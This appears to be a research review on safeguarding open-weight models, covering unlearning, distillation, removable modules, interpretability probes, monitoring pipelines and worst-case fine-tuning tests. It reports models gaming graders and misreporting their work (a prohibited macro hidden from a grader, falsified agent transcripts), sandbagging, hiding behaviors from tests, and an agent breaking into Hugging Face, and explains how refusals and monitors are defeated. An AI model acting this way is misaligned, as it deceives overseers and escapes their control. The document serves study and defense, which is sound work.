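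Lee and colleagues' new model copied its teacher's behavior without acquiring hidden knowledge of Korean, which the teacher had never seen. Developers don't normally have a teacher that never saw the material they want to remove, but they can put a model through ordinary unlearning and use it as the teacher. They then train a new model, starting from random weights, to match the teacher's predictions on ordinary text. The new model mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that the teacher no longer shows in its predictions.

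With all three unlearning methods tested, the distilled model relearned the forbidden subject more slowly than the unlearned model it was trained to imitate, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The quality of the unlearned model, or teacher, affected how well the distilled model, or student, resisted relearning. On arithmetic, the best teacher still got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and only 1.3% of the forbidden multiplication and division problems. A worse teacher got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant.

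Training a new model from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers

When α is 0, the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1, they become fully random. At values in between, the model keeps part of what it has learned, and distillation repairs the rest. A higher α makes the model more resistant but the repair slower. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

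The evidence is weaker for real models. The researchers applied a mild version, with α at 0.25, to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. The model became harder to retrain on dangerous biology and hacking in seven kinds of attack, but it scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge. Some other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability, so UNDO had no clear advantage. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used for the original training. A company with Google's data and computers could test whether more repair helps.

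A company that already plans to distill a large model and publish the smaller one can apply unlearning to the large model first for little extra money. It can also keep the original version on its own servers for customers who need the subject that was removed.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

The third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but tries to control where in the weights that knowledge is stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique. Ordinary training lets every example change every weight, whereas gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights each kind of example can change, so that knowledge of a subject collects in one part of the model. Deleting that part should then remove the knowledge.

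Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology. They reserved a small share of the weights in each layer of the model and treated the articles in three ways:

- Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
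- The remaining articles went through ordinary training.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on data that was half biology until it did as well on biology as a model trained normally on all the data. The strict filter in the table also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| How the researchers removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to restore it | Biology text used |
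|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filter on biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Removable weights | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The removable weights matched the strict filter while keeping more of the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. However, this approach needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same performance on general topics.

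This approach also copes better with labeling mistakes. When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model simply learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved weights soon specialize in the subject, and even unlabeled text about it then mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens. The share that leaked was

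965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If this trend continued in much larger models, developers could manage with imperfect labels, but the models tested were tiny.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each subject to every layer. The output of a layer is

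output = core(input) + m₁ · module₁(input) + … + m₄ · module₄(input)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. They trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Text about virology always changed the virology module and had a 50% chance of changing the shared core as well. Keeping it out of the core entirely would separate the subject better but also make the full model worse at it.

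Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A hospital with approved access could use the virology module over a hosted service, while other customers used only the core. The developer could also publish the core by itself, but would first have to delete the modules rather than just switch them off, because switching one back on fully restores the ability. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. For the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared, GRAM used a fifth as much computing as filtering, and its results were close to those of filtering on both the subjects kept and the subjects removed.

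GRAM also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured each model's remaining ability by how much training an ordinary model would need to match it. On the removed subjects, the filtered model matched an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the GRAM model matched one that had completed 60%. The 60% figure is still high, partly because general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject.

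Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion weights and found that GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. But they measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show whether a model can help someone carry out an attack. Their test of tamper resistance was also mild, since they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what the *Deep Ignorance* team used to attack its filtered models. They also don't know whether the separation survives the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, and they warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate skills that overlap heavily, as hacking and ordinary programming probably do.

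A later paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), used gradient routing to fine-tune models with up to 32 billion weights. It targeted unwanted behavior rather than dangerous knowledge, so it shows that the technique can run on larger models but not that it can isolate virology in them. The results for distillation and removable parts come from overlapping groups of researchers who tested their own methods. Alex Cloud, for example, is an author of the papers on UNDO, GRAM and the two gradient routing methods that preceded GRAM. Tests by other teams would be especially valuable, given what such tests revealed about TAR.

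### What a number of steps leaves out

Most of these results are measured in fine-tuning steps, which are convenient for researchers but a poor measure of security. A step can use a little text or a lot, and it costs far more on a model with a trillion weights than on one with a billion. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defense that raises an attacker's cost from $5 to $50 is ten times stronger by this measure, but it still stops almost nobody planning a serious attack.

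The number of steps a model withstands also depends on how well the attacker chooses the settings. The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood about 10,000 steps in their developers' tests. When Rosati and colleagues retested one of the filtered models, it scored above 60% on the biology questions after about 126 steps in one setting, but reached only 47.6% after 510 steps in the other. The comparison isn't exact, because the model started at 40.8% in the new test and some of that score may come from questions that are easy to guess, but the 126-step result should still be reported alongside the 10,000-step figure.

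Some attacks involve no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that such attacks also work on safeguards that leave harmful knowledge in the model. Counting the fine-tuning steps needed to undo a safeguard doesn't measure its resistance to these attacks.

A rating like those given to safes would better describe a model's resistance to tampering. Qi and colleagues note that a safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model's rating would specify the attacker's budget, skill, data and number of attempts, and would be based on the most successful attack rather than the average. It would probably have to expire, because computing gets cheaper and attackers learn new methods.

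### Whether data or expertise is the real barrier

If computing is cheap, tamper resistance has to rely on something else that attackers lack. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers expect the need for good training material to be that obstacle, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier it is. That probably depends on whether the model has suppressed the knowledge or never learned it, because recovering suppressed knowledge takes less training material than learning a subject from scratch.

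Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens of biology text to restore a model's knowledge of biology after ordinary unlearning, compared with 92 million after they removed the reserved weights. The larger amount is about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training data, which made up 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. An attacker can easily find that much text on general biology, since Wikipedia is free. There may not be that much text about a rare and dangerous laboratory technique, though an attacker who wants to teach a model one technique also needs much less of it.

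Expertise also matters, because someone who knows no virology can follow a guide to fine-tuning but can't easily tell whether the retrained model's answers are correct. A fluent wrong answer about a virus could waste months of laboratory work. Hacking attempts are easier to check, and practice material for hacking is plentiful, so a scarcity of data and expertise is more likely to protect against biological misuse than against hacking.

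### A fundamental limit or too little training

Defenses added after training keep failing, and researchers disagree about why. These defenses may be unable to work well because a model's knowledge is too spread out and entangled to remove afterwards, or developers may have applied them too briefly and too late. Casper and colleagues suggest running them for much longer or during pretraining, and training against a wider range of attacks, but they also say that post-training methods may have fundamental limits.

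One broad class of defenses works by slowing down further training. Rosati and colleagues developed one such defense, SpecDef, which rescales some of the weights so that the model answers as before but breaks down when someone tries to fine-tune it. Applying it to a model with 20 billion weights takes less than 15 seconds, and at high enough strength it stopped every standard fine-tuning attack they reported. But they also proved that an attacker who understands a defense of this kind can restore normal training speed by making the model larger. The effort this takes grows much more slowly than the strength of the defense, so strengthening the defense doesn't help much. SpecDef also obstructs all fine-tuning, including by legitimate users such as hospitals, which is a drawback for open models.

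The proof doesn't cover methods that remove the knowledge, such as distillation into a fresh model. An attacker who restores normal training speed in that model still has to teach it the subject.

Lee and colleagues' experiments offer some support for both views. Their bilingual model kept its Korean even after it had learned to imitate the English-only model almost perfectly, so training a finished model longer on the same outputs would probably not have helped. But UNDO, which also starts from a finished model, removed the knowledge when the researchers damaged enough of the weights and then repaired the model. This suggests that removal after training is possible but takes a large share of the compute that retraining would. Methods that use little compute probably fail because they change too little of the model, and running them longer would help only if it made them change more.

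Nobody has settled whether TAR would work better with much more training. Its 750 rounds of practice were very little training compared with pretraining, and they covered a narrow range of attacks. A developer could test this by starting the practice at several points during pretraining, varying the amount of computing for each version, and letting outside teams attack the results. If resistance kept rising with little loss of general ability, TAR would be a good method that had been applied too late. If resistance leveled off at a few hundred steps, developers would do better to use the computing for filtering, distillation or removable parts.

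## Interpretability: research that travels and monitors that do not

The bilingual model that seemed to have forgotten Korean still had the knowledge in its weights, though nobody could have discovered this from its output. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model between a question and its answer. Researchers have used it to look for hidden motives, trace faults to bad training data, and catch models that recognize a test without saying so. Anyone who has a model's weights can apply the published findings and tools to it. But a monitor that reads a running model protects people only if whoever runs the model installs the monitor.

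### Two ways to read a model

A model calculates a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at each layer for every token it processes. Unlike the weights, which stay the same, the activations change with every token. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can record all of them, but a hosted service normally returns only text.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has noticed that it is in a test. They run it on prompts that describe a test and on matching prompts from real users, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but imagine a model with three. If the averages are (2, 5, 1) for tests and (2, 1, 3) for real use, the difference is (0, 4, −2), and the probe scores a new activation (a, b, c) as

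score = 0 × a + 4 × b − 2 × c

The test average scores 18 and the real-use average scores −2, so the researcher might set the threshold halfway between them, at 8. An activation of (3, 4, 1) scores 14, so the probe flags it. Scoring an activation takes so little arithmetic that the probe can check every token.

The same difference can also change how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in Anthropic's safety tests because it recognized them as tests. Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic took the difference between the activations for "you're in a test" and for a conversation with a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop recognizing the tests, which made them informative again.

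A probe finds only what somebody built it to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in words without a question to guide it. The researchers, at Anthropic, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation *h* into a short text, V(h). The other sees only the text and learns to rebuild the activation from it, R(V(h)). Training reduces

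error = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

If the second copy can rebuild the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the same information. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on examples written by another Claude model, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about while reading a passage. The activations rebuilt by the finished tools had 20–40% as much error as guessing the average activation every time.

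In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This suggests that the description had captured a plan the model was using, though the failed attempts show that the method is imprecise.

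The tool's output can also be false. In the same example, it mentioned a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Researchers can catch that kind of error by reading the prompt, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model is planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that true claims about a text were more likely than false ones to recur at neighboring tokens.

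### Audits before release

A developer that finds a fault in a model before release can still retrain it, and the benefit remains whether or not it publishes the weights. In Anthropic's audits, descriptions of internal activity have helped researchers explain specific faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, so the researchers searched the training data and found foreign questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions prohibited and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions indicated that it was trying to mislead a grader, though its written output didn't mention a grader.

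Such audits can also show when to distrust an ordinary test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 16% of runs that checked for destructive actions while programming, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The paper's tool also flagged 2 of 50 internal programming sessions, but both were conversations about designing tests. Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, but rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged, as it should if the tool is measuring suspicion.

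In these cases, the researchers don't know how much they missed. To measure that, they train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask somebody else to find it.

Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from invented documents that the automated graders used in training have certain biases, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the model's odd behavior. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts with the new tool, but in less than 3% with other tools. Working without the training data matters for open-weight models because the people who download them rarely get it. The result also depended on reading the right layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but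 not the motive.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to publish a model that is more dangerous than it looks. One team at UK AISI prepared five models. Two, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, deliberately did worse on some tests than they could. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give any of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

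A second team had 160 working hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging. The probes detected one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But some harmless models improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning is therefore a good way to find out what a model can do, but it can't show whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which were trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, may be easier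 to restore than a model that sandbags strategically.

### Searching a downloaded model for hidden behavior

A hospital or government that downloads a model may want to know whether someone has planted a hidden behavior in it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made and published 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for practicing this kind of detection. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety, and was trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questions the model and submits ten guesses about its behavior, and succeeds if any of them is right.

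| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activations pushed toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus forced opening words for many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many pieces of raw text to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. The best method gives the target plain text to continue, without marking it as a conversation. This can bring out material that the model has learned to withhold as an assistant. None of the three methods reads activations, but they require control over the exact text that goes into the model, which a person running the weights always has and an ordinary chat application doesn't provide.

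Tools that read or change activations helped on the easier targets. On models that had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did about 4 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Some tools produced misleading clues. For example, pushing a model's activations toward honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the investigator wasted effort following up.

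These success rates are higher than a real search would achieve. Every target had a planted behavior, so the investigator never had to recognize a model without one, and it had ten guesses. The hidden behaviors also came from narrow fine-tuning, which earlier research suggests leaves unusually clear traces. In that research, an AI agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning was much better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning than one that could only ask questions. A hospital with both the original and modified models could make the same comparison, but it would learn little about flaws already in the original.

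### Monitors that read a running model

Companies also use these tools to monitor models in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to monitor models inside the company. Probes form the bottom layer, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

When misbehavior is rare, even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms, which is why a company would use so many layers. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 1,000,000 tasks in a day and misbehave in 10 of them. A probe that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 9 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones. If an AI reviewer then keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, people receive about 8 real cases and 100 false alarms, which they can check by hand.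 Each layer that removes false alarms also loses some real cases.

Written descriptions of activations are more informative than a probe's score but cost far more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token session at one layer would take

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 tokens

The researchers instead described 50 randomly chosen tokens per session, which can miss a brief thought. If the model's suspicion appeared at only 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 82% of the time. Something similar apparently happened in a blackmail test, where the model wrote that it was suspicious more often than the tool detected suspicion.

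Developers increasingly want such monitors because the written reasoning they currently read may become less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Lindsey, tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring methods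 as new and their limits as poorly understood.

A monitor also works only if the operator runs it. After its experimental model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, also found no sign in the incident reports that anyone had read the model's activations. If a leading developer can leave a monitor off during its own risky tests, thousands of smaller operators will too.

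For an open-weight model, a monitor that reads activations is therefore a hosted safeguard, even though it uses the model's internal state. A bank may install one to watch its own agents, but a criminal won't. Developers could make monitors more common by publishing probes with the weights, along with the examples used to build them. An operator who fine-tunes the model could then check whether the probes still work and rebuild them if they don't.

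### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Much of the evidence above depends on Meta's decision to publish Llama's weights. UK AISI could train models to sandbag and then examine their internals without asking Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same model and a tool for reading its activations that the interpretability company Goodfire had published. They then released their own models, training data and code for others to test. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones.

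Closed-weight developers also contribute to this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished tools for several open models, although most of their results concern Claude. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved another Anthropic method, which shows what concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. They released the code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so a student outside Anthropic can check whether the method works on that model.

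Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its interpretability experiments on Claude. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 had to choose an odd number but saw a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always chose an even number without mentioning the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers found that this behavior seemed impossible to reproduce through the public API, so outsiders can't repeat even the part of the experiment that doesn't require access to activations.

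A developer could instead let selected researchers study activations on its own servers. This would keep the weights private, but the researchers would depend on the company's cooperation and on what it had kept. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, and it couldn't rule out more convincing ones it had missed. With a working copy of the model, the investigators could have replayed parts of the incident and compared the activations with what the agents had written.

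Independent checking is therefore a strong reason to publish some capable models, but not every model. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, did useful work in 2026 on a model from 2024. Understanding how a safeguard works can also help someone remove it.

### Whether findings carry over to larger closed models

An older open model is a good substitute only if what researchers learn from it also holds for the newest closed models. Outsiders can't check this directly, but the evidence suggests that general findings and methods carry over better than details.

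In the rhyme experiment, for example, Anthropic first found that Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, planned its rhymes ahead, and later found the same in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, replacing the activation at the end of the first line, at the layer where researchers had located the plan, consistently changed the rhyme. This technique didn't transfer directly to Opus 4.6, where the same replacement, at a layer chosen for other reasons, had no effect and the researchers had to use a less direct method.

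The method for turning activations into text has worked on three Claude models and on open ones such as Google's Gemma-3-27B, but each needs its own training. For Gemma, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, that would cost

36 × 16 × $3 = $1,728

A university can afford this, though it would cost much more for the largest models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that the tools also seemed to work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained for, but didn't study this carefully. If further research confirms it, one published tool could work on the thousands of modified versions of a popular open-weight model.

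Some negative results have carried over as well. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation down into recognizable features, were for years the most popular tool in the field. Nanda, whose team works at Google DeepMind, reports that they performed worse than probes and other simple methods when researchers already knew what concept they wanted to detect or change. He still considers them good for suggesting unexpected explanations. The audits were an opportunity to use them that way, but they helped little on Llama in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests and did not reliably help on Haiku 3.5 in Anthropic's. They did help with particular targets. For one Llama model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts.

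It is harder to know whether newer findings apply to the leading companies' models. Goodfire recently reported that most individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, have a single recognizable role. In its experiments, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If this is generally true, models are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the work should apply to the leading companies' models but points out that outsiders can't tell while their designs are secret.

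How a model was trained may matter even more than its size. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 targets all started from the same Llama model, yet tools that helped the investigator with some targets made it worse on others. The leading closed models have also had far more reinforcement learning and work for hours as agents. Henry quotes Nanda's team as warning in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. A successful audit of a small open chatbot is therefore weak evidence about a large closed agent. Closed-weight developers could provide better evidence at little risk by running the published tools on their own models and reporting both failures and successes.

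## Testing a model before its weights are released

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model extra practice in biology, it scored above human experts. A company about to publish a model's weights has to plan for the score after retraining, while a company that only hosts the model can rely somewhat on the original score, because its customers get the version it serves.

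### What a test of the hosted product leaves out

A safety test of a hosted product measures the model together with the filters around it. A developer planning to publish the weights has to test the model without those filters. Removing them can change the result a lot, as Concordia AI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Testing the bare model is still not enough, because users can change it. The decision to publish concerns every version people could afford to make from the weights. A developer can't test all of these versions, but it can try to make and test the most dangerous one.

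Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release. They warn that if nobody tests altered versions, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve the published scores but disappear after a little training.

### How a worst-case test works

In a *worst-case fine-tuning test*, the developer fine-tunes the model before release as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous it could become. The developer must first decide what kind of attacker to imitate. OpenAI assumed a skilled group with good training software, the ability to collect specialized material, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It also assumed that the group could not train a comparable model from scratch, because a group able to do so would gain little from the release.

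The developer then removes the model's refusals and checks that it keeps its general ability. The developer also trains the model to do better in the dangerous field, with whatever tools an attacker would give it, such as a web browser.

Developers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon by giving it harmless substitute tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, because they can't let it help build a real one. They compare its scores with those of human experts, models that people can already use, and models they have already judged against a fixed danger level.

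Despite its name, the test can't establish the worst case. The altered model may fall short of the danger level only because the testers chose a poor method, and someone else may find a better one after the release. Casper and colleagues note that simple changes can sometimes raise a model's abilities well above its advertised scores, and that researchers understand this poorly for open-weight models. But OpenAI used the same training software that it uses for its own products, which few attackers can match. The test is therefore better evidence of what attackers can do in the month of release than of what they can do two years later, when they will have better tools for altering the same weights.

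Such a test also produces a dangerous model. OpenAI did not publish the altered weights and described its method only in outline. A developer that runs the test has to guard the resulting model at least as carefully as its other models.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI's safety rules tracked three sources of severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues tested the first two and left out self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near dangerous in that area. OpenAI calls its threshold for danger "High", and a model reaches it in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

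Removing the refusals was easy. The altered model refused almost none of the unsafe requests, and small adjustments to the training settings preserved its general ability.

In biology, the researchers compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own tests, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on unwritten laboratory know-how and did worse on everything else. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the worst-case version did about as well as o3 on average.

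Compared with other open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but often by a small margin. It roughly tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on laboratory know-how and slightly beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 on questions about procedures. On the SecureBio tests, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser. It clearly beat all the other open-weight models on a new troubleshooting test.

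For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on puzzles from security competitions and tested it on harder puzzles and on small simulated networks. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered well below High in this field.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological ability to what open-weight models already offered, without greatly advancing it. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025, and the researchers say their study contributed to that decision.

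The comparison with rival models, if anything, overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and compared the worst version of it with ordinary versions of the others. Fine-tuning the rivals in the same way would probably have narrowed the gap. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI itself judged that o3 was below High, and by then it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The altered gpt-oss was below High, but possibly not by much.

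Outsiders checked the method within limits OpenAI set. METR (2025) could recommend improvements only if they concerned catastrophic risk, used data OpenAI could get, and took no more than 14 business days to carry out. It reviewed how OpenAI tested the model but not whether OpenAI should publish it.

The study also showed that OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss had failed. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. It then removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and the two did about equally well in biology. Without the worst-case test, OpenAI might have kept counting the smaller datasets as protection.

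### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) dates the release of Inkling, the company's first model, to July 15, 2026, and lists fine-tuning among the uses the release is meant to support. Testing altered versions of such a model therefore covers its intended use as well as abuse.

The company ran its own tests on Inkling and Inkling-Small, covering ordinary misuse, dangerous fields such as weapons and hacking, and harmful requests in 17 languages that combined text, images and sound. The last group paired each harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one, which also detects models that refuse too much. Both models scored about the same as other open-weight models.

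Four outside organizations also got early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested for harm to vulnerable users, such as encouragement of self-harm. A fine-tuning study also tested for the models' worst-case abilities.

Thinking Machines' assessment was broader than OpenAI's and included more outside testing, but the company mainly used it to judge marginal risk, which it found to be low. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still make a harmful ability easier to use, for example because it accepts photographs or is simple to customize. The company says it considered both factors.

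### Refusals across 21 models

A developer that cannot afford a full worst-case test can at least stop counting refusals as protection against attackers. The best evidence for this is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 small open-weight models, including five to which other researchers had added defenses. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, about 7,500 attempts in all.

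The researchers scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on whether their answers to harmful requests were compliant, specific and convincing. An attempt counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This rule excludes models that comply with every request but can answer few factual questions correctly. One Qwen model dropped from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test when the researchers optimized only for harmful answers.

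Each model's score rose above 0.74 with at least one method. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defense, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, two models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

The researchers also applied seven published defenses themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data. Against this attack, a defense called Booster cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Many inventors of such defenses had a weaker attacker in mind, which helps explain why they report better results than outsiders do. Another defense made no difference to deliberate attacks but slightly reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26, so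 it might be worth including for well-meaning users.

TamperBench measures whether an altered model will answer, but a convincing answer about a weapon can still be wrong. After tampering, instruction-trained Llama models often scored higher than versions without that training. They refused about as often but gave better answers. Refusals tend to be equally fragile in weak and strong models, but what an attacker gains by removing them depends on the model's ability. OpenAI's study therefore also measured ability in biology and hacking. Hossain and colleagues also did not study models that had never learned the dangerous material.

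### Marginal risk

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied at least partly on marginal risk, comparing their models with what attackers could already download. That is reasonable for a single decision, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In a hypothetical example, developers accept a release if it scores no more than 4 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability, and experts believe that serious danger begins at 60. If the best open-weight model scores 44, five releases in a row can each add 4 points and pass. The fifth scores 64, which is above the danger threshold, even though every developer followed the rule and raised the score only slightly.

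Measurement error makes this worse. Testers often describe a new model as "within noise" of an older one, meaning the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. A series of small but real improvements can go unrecorded this way.

The baseline can also rise very quickly. A new model's score of 80% on Moonshot's exploit test would have been an alarming jump over Kimi K3, but no improvement over its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

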